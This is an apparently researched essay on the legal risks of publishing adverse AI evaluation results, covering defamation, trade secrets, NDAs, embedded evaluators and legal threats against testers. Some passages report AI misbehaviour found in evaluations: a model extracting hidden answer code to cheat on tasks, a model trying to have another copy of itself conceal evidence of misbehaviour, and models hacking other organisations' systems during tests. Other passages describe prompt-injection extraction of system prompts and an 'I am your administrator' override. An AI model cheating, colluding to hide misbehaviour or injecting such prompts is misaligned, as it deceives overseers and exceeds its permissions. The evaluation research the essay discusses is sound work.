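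English law is harder on defendants in one respect, because they have to prove that a defamatory statement is true. But under the Defamation Act 2013, a company that trades for profit can't sue unless the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Section 6 of the Act also protects a statement on a scientific matter in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed its merit before publication. This protection applies even if the statement turns out to be wrong, but not if it is shown to have been made with malice. Fair and accurate summaries of the journal article are also protected.

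A rival lab can use section 6 because the defense depends on the journal's review, not on who employs the authors. Its main weakness for AI is that it doesn't cover preprints or blog posts, and it isn't clear whether conference proceedings count as a journal. A tester who publishes outside a journal would have to rely on other defenses, such as truth, honest opinion, or a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest.

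### The example sentence in three versions

The university group could publish only the numbers: "On 1,000 harmful requests, Developer B's model complied with 180 and the other model with 60." If the group includes the version, the date and the scoring rule, this is about as safe as an adverse finding can be. If scoring mistakes had inflated both counts and the true figures were 155 and 31, the sentence would be false, but US courts overlook errors that don't change the damaging substance of a statement. The true figures would still be damaging, because Developer B's model would have complied five times as often as the other model, rather than three times.

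The rival lab could publish the same sentence in a technical paper with little more risk, as long as it explained how it chose the requests. If it hid that it had picked categories in which its own model did well, it would lose the protection of *ONY*, which requires an accurate description of the method.

"Developer B's model is unsafe" is riskier, and the risk depends largely on context. If the statement comes directly after the numbers, readers can see that it is the authors' judgment of an 18% compliance rate, and US courts usually protect opinions based on facts given to the reader. If it is a headline with no numbers, it suggests that the authors have further proof. Adding "in our opinion" wouldn't help, since the Supreme Court has held that a false accusation is still a false accusation when the speaker calls it an opinion. "Developer B knew its model was unsafe" would be a serious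 mistake, because it accuses the company of misconduct, and counting the model's answers can't show what the company knew.

The word "unsafe" in the rival lab's advertising is probably too vague to be literally false, so Developer B would need evidence that it misled customers. But vague claims aren't always protected. In a dispute between two online shops, a court held that "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" was potentially falsifiable and not just sales talk (Tushnet 2026, *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*).

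The legal risk is greatest when the rival lab puts the same chart in its sales deck, with bars at 18% and 6% under the title "Tests show B's model is three times as likely to help criminals". The lab is then using the chart to sell a competing product to customers rather than to inform a journal's readers, and the title claims more than the test can show. Developer B could bring a Lanham Act claim without proving that anyone at the lab knew the title overstated the result.

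The lab might argue that a private presentation isn't advertising. That argument could succeed for a single meeting, but in 1996 a federal appeals court held that a Coca-Cola presentation to a small number of bottlers was advertising because the market had so few potential customers. AI developers also sell to a limited number of large companies, and their salespeople tend to reuse slides.

The chart would be much easier to defend if the lab retitled it "Share of 1,000 harmful requests answered" and listed the model versions and test date below the title. Under *Groupe SEB*, a court would then judge the chart by that definition. The lab would also have to replace the slide when Developer B released a new version.

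## When does a finding reveal a secret or break a confidence?

If the university group counted correctly, truth is its best defense against a defamation suit, but it is no defense to a claim that the paper revealed Developer B's secrets. Trade-secret law can apply even to people who never signed an agreement, though Developer B would have a weak claim against someone who only counted its model's answers. Evaluators with early access to a model and employees who work on it face a much greater legal risk, because they have usually promised confidentiality.

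### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

The owner must then prove misappropriation. This covers acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using one without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained that way. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes an express exclusion for reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Independent development and gathering information from public sources are also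 generally lawful, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a similar definition. It expressly allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a publicly available product. They may do the same with a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it.

A trade-secret claim is more dangerous than a contract claim in two ways. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, a US court can add up to twice the actual damages. Developer B can also sue a newspaper that never accepted its terms, if the newspaper had reason to know that its source was breaking a duty of secrecy. But US judges are reluctant to block publication. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from posting Ford's internal documents, although its publisher had probably violated trade-secret law.

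### What a test of a model could reveal

The number 180 is very far from a trade secret. Like the results in the CrowdStrike case, it measures how well a product performs without revealing how the product works, and any customer could get it by sending the same 1,000 requests.

Hidden instructions are harder to classify. Developers usually begin each conversation with a system prompt that tells the model how to behave, and the prompt's content can itself be an adverse finding. In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI, Grok's maker, blamed an employee's unapproved change and said that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected. That statement would have made it hard for xAI to argue that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the prompt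 secret. A company that tells its model never to reveal the prompt, and blocks attempts to extract it, has a better argument.

Hidden reasoning is valuable to competitors, who could train their own models on it. Suppose the university group got Developer B's model to reveal its reasoning and found that the reasoning contradicted the visible answer in 40 cases. The group could publish that count without printing any of the reasoning. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because acquiring a secret by improper means is misappropriation, whatever the group later publishes.

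Details of a model's architecture are more clearly secret, and testers can sometimes work them out from outside. In 2024 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers used ordinary API queries to find the width of an internal layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They described the attack but withheld the width at OpenAI's request. Readers lost very little, because the paper's purpose was to show that the attack worked.

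A full list of training sources could also be a trade secret. A paper showing that a model recites a newspaper article reveals one probable source, but the article isn't the developer's secret, and other customers may be able to get the same text from the model.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

No court has definitively decided whether using prompts to extract a model's system prompt is theft or reverse engineering, according to *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Kilpatrick. The best opportunity for a ruling came in 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued three competitors.

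OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of the "crown jewels" of its product. It accused Pathway Medical of getting into the service with stolen medical credentials and then extracting the prompt through "prompt injection", meaning inputs written to override a model's instructions. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the complaint against Doximity also alleged that a competitor had posed as a medical professional.

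The defendants in one of the suits replied that the prompt couldn't be secret, since they had just asked the assistant for it and anyone could do the same. The law firm Steptoe compares this to arguing that hardware has no secrets if anyone can buy it and take it apart. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims from that suit but kept its claim for breach of contract.

None of the suits resolved the question. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case to pursue those allegations against Doximity instead, and then settled with Doximity. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the Pathway case left the question unanswered. The third defendant, Veracity Health, had already settled in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

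Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule on prompt injection. Kilpatrick thinks existing authority favors treating it as improper. The law professor James Grimmelmann, interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), called prompt extraction a widely practiced form of reverse engineering, but said that stolen credentials would change the analysis.

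That distinction is sensible, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and using someone else's medical license to open an account clearly qualifies. A tester who tells Developer B's model "I am your administrator" deceives no person at the company, so it is much less clear that this misrepresents anything to Developer B. Red teamers do this constantly, but they can at least avoid the more serious problem by opening accounts under their real names.

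### A contract ban on reverse engineering

Most developers' terms forbid reverse engineering. The university group would probably breach such a clause by extracting Developer B's system prompt. Developer B could then sue for breach of contract, but would have difficulty proving loss. It is uncertain whether the breach would also turn lawful reverse engineering into trade-secret theft.

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats this as an open question. It argues that a customer who accepts the terms and then extracts outputs on a large scale is no longer an "arms-length reverse engineer". But in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge held that a license agreement's ban on reverse engineering did not make it an improper means under California's trade-secret law.

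The California decision seems more convincing. A promise not to take a product apart is different from a promise to keep its contents secret, and of the two, only breaking a duty of secrecy is on the federal list of improper means. If standard terms could change the definition of theft, every company could decide for itself which tests were lawful. A court might still rule differently if the terms also declared the system prompt confidential.

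The scale of a test can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could still be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. The university group also sends its requests by program, but one person could type 1,000 requests in a week or two. The group would publish a count, whereas the defendants in *Compulife* took much of a competitor's database.

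European law gives contracts more weight. The directive's preamble treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though national law can limit such agreements. The university group could reply that Developer B's model is available to the public, and that the condition about legal duties applies only to products in a tester's possession, a reading the directive's wording allows but doesn't require.

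### Testing under a confidentiality agreement

Suppose Developer B gives the university group access to a new model three weeks before release, under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The group runs its test and again counts 180 harmful answers. No one else can measure that number yet, and competitors might value it, so it could be a trade secret as well as confidential information under the NDA. Once Developer B releases the model, anyone can run the test, so the number is no longer secret.

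The NDA might still cover the earlier result. Most NDAs exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, but Developer B could argue that the group's exact count never became public. The group can avoid this argument by repeating the test through an ordinary account after release and publishing only the new count, much as NSS Labs relied on a separate copy of CrowdStrike's software. Developer B's ordinary terms would still apply, and the NDA might limit the group's use of anything it learned earlier, including which requests worked best.

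METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator can publish under an NDA. METR (2026) tested the model in June 2026, before its release, with access to its raw chain of thought and a version without some of its safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, but METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

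The approved post included unflattering findings. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. The cheating made METR's main measurement, the length of task that the model completes half the time, almost useless, because the result was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also reported that the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR knew about this only because OpenAI had shared information on internal incidents.

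OpenAI therefore approved the publication of an adverse finding. But METR writes that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. One approved post is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a worse result.

Evaluators have to restrict information internally too. METR (2026) sorts it into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Other METR staff may not know which developer their colleagues are working with. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but because of them, someone studying a similar problem at another company may never hear of the result.

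### Who controls publication at Anthropic and OpenAI

Newer agreements put evaluators inside the company and limit its control over their reports. The table compares what evaluators and developers have disclosed about the terms.

| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed the approval requirement and OpenAI's right to block some conclusions |
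| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | OpenAI can request redactions and delay, and bars results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |
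| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delay | The conditions and limitations of the work |

METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts more weight on Anthropic's power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

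METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from that post, which seems broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic describes. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so how much gets published depends heavily on Anthropic's restraint. The arrangement is credible because METR has the right to tell readers about important redactions, so they would know if Anthropic used its power heavily.

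METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in that review. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The dispute was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

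Readers could therefore learn that the private report was less confident than the public one, a fact that a company might want to keep confidential. This disclosure is better evidence of METR's independence than the lack of a formal veto. METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report with access to five passages missing from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

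OpenAI's arrangement with its four embedded assessors is more restrictive. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. But if the finding is only embarrassing, a delay could keep it from customers until a newer model has replaced the one tested.

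Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in the most detail. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will work at OpenAI and decides on each request for further access during the six-week pilot. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. If they disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

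That committee matters most for internal-only models. Transluce will examine at least one but can't report on it publicly. If 18% of harmful requests succeeded on an internal model, the committee would find out without the public knowing. The restriction has a commercial purpose, since the result could reveal what OpenAI is developing. But companies use such models for their own research before anyone else can test them, so outsiders have no other way to learn of the problem.

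Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

Critics mainly object to the evaluators' limited access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet that pledge. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint, and Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Limited access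 also affects what readers learn, because even an evaluator with full control over the text can't report on a document it never saw.

### May an evaluator compare the developer with its rivals?

Transluce's published terms don't forbid comparing OpenAI with its competitors, though a fair comparison would be difficult. Transluce could send the same requests to released models from several companies, but it could compare OpenAI's internal tests with another developer's only if that developer gave it similar access.

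METR is better placed because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a sentence like "Anthropic's monitoring caught twice as many incidents as OpenAI's" would use non-public information from both companies. Each could ask METR to redact its own figure, and the comparison couldn't be published without both. METR would also have to avoid telling either company what it had learned at the other.

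Their largest joint exercise suggests that evaluators may hold back even when several companies cooperate. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise, but that statement doesn't cover what METR itself chose to leave out.

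Caution is reasonable because the companies may record incidents differently, and a ranking could favor the company that searches least hard for them. METR also needs the companies' cooperation for its next report. Readers can't tell how much each reason mattered. For now, comparisons based on public access are easier to publish, but they provide much less information about how companies use their models internally.

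### Employees who know about a bad result

Employees often know about adverse findings before outsiders do. Their employment contracts normally require them to keep company information confidential, and this duty usually continues after they leave. Some also sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize the company even if what they say is true and based only on public information.

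OpenAI used such clauses in its exit agreements until 2024. That May, Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. After the report, OpenAI released most former employees from the clause. While the clause was in force, a former employee could have broken it by publicly agreeing with the university group's paper.

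Confidentiality also restricts people who move to a competitor. If one of Developer B's engineers joined the rival lab, the lab couldn't safely publish the failure rates the engineer remembered from internal tests, but it could still ask general questions about the engineer's old job. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

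US law protects some disclosures despite these duties. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for reporting them. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

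The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk involves events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An 18% compliance rate on requests about shoplifting wouldn't qualify, but the same rate on requests about biological weapons might.

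SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who gives the result to a newspaper or posts it online. It also covers only employees, so a METR evaluator working in Anthropic's offices probably can't rely on it. The EU directive, by contrast, excuses a person who discloses a trade secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. They don't have to go to an official first.

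## Do these threats keep findings unpublished?

The effect of these threats is hard to measure. If the university group dropped its paper after a warning from Developer B, outsiders would probably never learn that the paper had existed. AI companies have sent testers warnings and closed their accounts, but in the best-documented cases the results still came out. The clearest evidence that legal pressure can wear down a critic comes from a social media company's repeated lawsuits.

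### Suspensions and warnings at AI companies

Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen in late 2023 while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted films. Short prompts, some naming no film, produced images almost identical to frames from well-known movies. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten such research with suspension or legal action. In its terms, the company warned users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

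Southen published anyway. In January 2024, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presented the images in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They also reported Midjourney's bans, which had made the work slower and more expensive and were themselves unflattering to the company.

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended researchers. Among the four, Midjourney did so most often, and OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Without details of the other cases, readers can't tell whether any of those suspensions kept a finding from being published.

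In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering but shows users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI then emailed some users who had asked about the hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. According to Futurism, some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others thought the word "reasoning" alone had been enough. Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's bug bounty programs for generative AI, received a warning after trying jailbreaks and complained publicly that it hindered his safety research. OpenAI said that hiding the reasoning let it monitor the model's unfiltered thinking, but also acknowledged a competitive advantage. No one has identified a finding that these emails suppressed, but testers who can't tell which words triggered a warning may avoid the whole subject.

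Companies have reacted most sharply to findings that could help someone sue them. Longpre and colleagues report three examples. Midjourney's new penalties concerned copyright. Meta's Llama 2 license ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's own tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this accusation as a defendant, which is much less threatening than suing a tester, but other people collecting evidence of copying would have noticed it.

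Critics of AI companies have also faced legal demands unrelated to testing. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project. Both groups publicized the subpoenas. Responding to a subpoena takes a small organization's time and money even if nobody has accused it of anything.

The best-documented omission from an AI comparison is the name of a provider, which Stenstrom and colleagues called "Provider P". They withheld it because they had read the contract, not because anyone had threatened them. Most testers probably don't read the contract.

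### What researchers say when asked

Security researchers have reported flaws to unwilling companies for decades. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (a US government agency), reports a large 2016 survey of them. The agency had convened a group of companies, researchers and civil society organizations to study how people report software flaws. The group received 414 responses from researchers, about half of them in the United States. It had advertised the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected respondents to have more experience of disclosure than researchers in general.

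Respondents were asked what reasons for hesitation, if any, occur to them when deciding whether to disclose or report a flaw. They could tick any of seven reasons, and 60% ticked "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action". This figure measures worry and doesn't measure how many people gave up. On a separate question about their usual behavior, only 4% said they did not disclose the flaws they found. The report concludes that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it may change how researchers disclose.

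That 4% could understate the problem. Respondents had to choose the one answer that best described their usual behavior, so a researcher who reported nine flaws and withheld a tenth would count as disclosing. The question also covered private reports to the vendor, which are much less likely to provoke a lawsuit than a public comparison with a competitor.

In a newer survey, *Under Pressure*, Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked whether people had backed down. They received answers from 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover security. They recruited through their own websites and social media, and expected people who had received threats to be more likely to respond. About half said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action over their work. Most of these threats came as messages or lawyers' letters, and only 8% of the people who had received one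 reported a lawsuit.

Of the respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% said they had never retracted or changed their work because of one. If the rest all answered yes, more than a third had done so at least once. Of those threatened by criminals, 85% did not retract or change anything, even though some had received death threats. The samples are too small to measure the gap precisely, but respondents' comments may help explain it. Employers sometimes made the decision for the researcher. One respondent delayed publishing because "My company didn't want to deal with legal intimidation". Others backed down because they had no lawyer or employer to support them.

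The authors also asked, "Has the fear of threats ever affected your research or reporting?" and 44% said yes. The question covered threats from criminals as well as from companies, so this figure doesn't show how many people were affected by threats from companies.

Neither survey was about AI evaluation, and the risks differ. A security researcher can often study a program on her own computer for years without the vendor's cooperation, whereas the university group needs Developer B to keep answering its requests. The surveys may therefore miss how much AI testers worry about losing access. They may also exaggerate how much testers worry about lawsuits, since AI developers have hardly ever sued them.

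Longpre and colleagues' discussions with AI researchers are more relevant, though they produced no percentages. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something, then imitated them. Some had an incentive to choose milder attacks, or to test text models instead of more provocative image models. If this is common, fear mostly affects which tests people run. The university group might replace its 1,000 requests for help with crimes with 1,000 trivia questions, publish every result, and not think it had suppressed anything.

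### When social media companies acted

AI developers close accounts, and Facebook did the same to researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. The researchers had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded that they stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, saying that a Federal Trade Commission order required it to protect users' privacy. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers said they also lost the access they used to study vaccine misinformation, so the dispute over one project interrupted another without any lawsuit.

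In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. Its main legal claims were that CCDH had collected data in breach of X's terms and had accessed other data without authorization. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

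Developer B could take the same approach to the university group's accurate count. It failed for X in California, where Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under the state's anti-SLAPP law. He wrote that X was "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods" (Fortune, 2024). CCDH's lawyers had suggested a useful test, asking whether X would have sued if CCDH had collected the same data and thrown it away, and Breyer thought that unlikely.

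X appealed. Even a defendant who wins quickly may therefore have to keep paying lawyers. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported CCDH in a brief published as EFF's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). EFF said the groups didn't want X to use contract law and an anti-hacking statute to stifle CCDH's speech.

Since an October 2025 ruling, defendants in California's federal courts can no longer appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case under the anti-SLAPP law (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). They usually have to go through the rest of the case before they can appeal, including the expensive exchange of evidence.

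X's dispute with Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, has gone much worse for the critic. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of large companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in Texas, alleging that Media Matters had manufactured these pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page until the ads appeared. The complaint resembles Suzuki's against *Consumer Reports*, and a developer could make a similar one against a red team.

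Federal courts in Texas don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, so Media Matters lacked the defense that had worked for CCDH. The judge let the case proceed. In April 2026 he ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). Such an order would alarm an evaluator that relies on confidential sources inside AI companies.

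X also sued Media Matters abroad, and Media Matters responded with a suit of its own (Michigan Public, *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*, 2025). A California judge blocked X's case in Ireland, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025).

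Media Matters had spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months by July 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That total includes the cost of responding to a federal investigation as well as Musk's lawsuits. Fox News (2025), relaying the same report, said that the group had cut staff and reportedly scaled back its criticism of Musk and the Federal Trade Commission. If so, X had curbed some of the group's criticism without winning its case.

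Courts have considered self-censorship at Media Matters in a different dispute, over an investigation that Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened into the group after the same article. A federal judge found that Paxton's demands had caused Media Matters "to self-censor when making research and publication decisions", according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters*. On appeal, Edwards (2025) upheld the order against Paxton in *Media Matters v. Paxton*. A second appeals judge agreed with the result but, as Courthouse News reports, didn't think the chilling effect was enough to show harm. The finding is unusually good evidence that investigators can silence a publisher, but Paxton had state powers that an AI developer lacks.

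X's suit against advertisers had an even faster effect. In August 2024 X accused the World Federation of Advertisers of organizing a boycott through its Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a group that helped brands avoid harmful content. The federation announced within days that it would close the group. A judge dismissed X's case in March 2026 because X had not shown a harm that antitrust law covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). The group stayed closed, and the federation promised in a settlement not to revive it or start anything similar, as Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* reports. The group was not a research organization, but a small evaluator facing a similar suit could also decide to close.

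X is an unusually aggressive litigant, so its record is a poor guide to what Anthropic or Google would do. That record is more relevant to anyone testing Grok, since Grok's maker bought X in March 2025.

### Harsh results that brought no lawsuit

Researchers often publish damaging findings about AI models. In August 2026, two outside testers reported that leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise other organizations' systems during tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one of the testers, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No lawsuit appears to have followed these findings.

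University researchers have also published a lot. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues could cite about twenty studies that had found weaknesses in released models, for example by translating requests into less common languages or using persuasion techniques. Several people who wrote those studies also signed the paper about chilling effects, so they had evidently worried about publishing but did it anyway. OpenAI's terms prohibited much of this work, but its models were still among the most popular to attack because so many people used them and the API made testing easy.

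This is strong evidence that developers have not silenced critical research in general, but weaker evidence about the people with the most to lose. The UK institute is part of a government, and no developer would casually sue it or cut off its access. Jailbreak studies also give developers free information about what to fix, so developers have some reason to tolerate them. They gain much less from a study that shows customers a competitor's model is better.

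### The findings nobody sees

In another invented example, 100 teams each obtain a bad result about Developer B's model. Seventy belong to large institutions, and all of them publish. The other 30 are students or freelancers, and two-thirds of them (20 teams) get nervous and give up. The field still looks healthy to an outsider, who sees 80 critical papers and no lawsuits.

The absence of lawsuits also gives a student only limited reassurance. The true risk may be close to zero, but a student has no good way to find out. If each paper had the same independent chance *p* of provoking a suit, the chance of seeing none after 80 papers would be (1 − *p*)^80. That chance stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3.7%, so 80 papers without a suit can't rule out a risk of that size. At 3.7%, a $200,000 defense would have an expected cost of $7,400, about thirty times what Stenstrom and colleagues spent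 on usage fees for their whole comparison.

Each kind of evidence leaves out different people:

| Evidence | Who is likely to be missing | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of suspensions and threats | Testers who keep quiet to protect their remaining access | A company acted against a tester, though seldom that a finding was lost |
| Surveys | People who left the field, and people with too little interest to respond | Fear is common among respondents |
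| Lawsuits | Testers who gave in after a lawyer's letter | What it costs to resist, and who wins |
| Published adverse findings | Everyone who dropped a finding | People in a similar position can publish |

Even a complete list of abandoned studies wouldn't show whether threats keep findings unpublished, because teams also drop results when they find a mistake, run out of money or decide that nobody will care. Researchers' own explanations need some caution too, since fear of a threat is a more flattering reason than an error in their own work, such as a broken scoring script.

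### Who is most likely to hold back?

There is little reason to think these threats deter government institutes or well-known university groups that publish jailbreaks or safety scores. These groups have published harsh results for years, and the worst consequence has been some closed accounts. Losing the chance to test the next model is a greater risk for them than being sued.

The deterrent effect is considerably stronger for students, freelancers and small nonprofits. They often depend on a single account, and respondents to the 2026 survey cited a lack of support from an employer or lawyer as one reason for retracting. The evidence also suggests that they change what they study, which leaves no rejected paper as a record. Anyone documenting copyright infringement has extra reason for caution, whatever their resources, because companies have treated that work as preparation for a lawsuit.

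Organizations that do testing for a living have verifiably limited what they publish. NSS Labs left out the names of low scorers, and METR left out comparisons between companies. Neither decision proves that fear was the reason, but both organizations needed vendors' cooperation for future work.

If rival labs withheld findings, fear of a lawsuit would be a poor explanation, because they can afford lawyers and already have their own models to work on. They have more reason to worry that Developer B will test their models in return.

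## How do rival developers report on each other's models?

Two rival developers could avoid a series of hostile papers by agreeing to test each other's models and publish on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, and each published unflattering results about the other. Developers also publish findings about competitors without any agreement, but they report a rival's capability scores much more readily than its safety failures.

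### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company published its own report on August 27.

According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. For example, a filter that blocks a dangerous request before it reaches the model would hide how the model itself responds. The results therefore describe models with weaker safeguards than the versions ordinary customers used.

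OpenAI's report responds to Anthropic's findings and lists problems that its newer model, GPT-5, had reduced, so OpenAI must have known at least the main findings before publication day. The report doesn't say whether the companies exchanged full drafts or could ask each other for changes. One may have persuaded the other to soften a sentence, though plenty of harsh material remained.

About seven weeks passed between the tests and the reports. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, so each company could tell customers that the criticism concerned older models.

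### What OpenAI found in Claude

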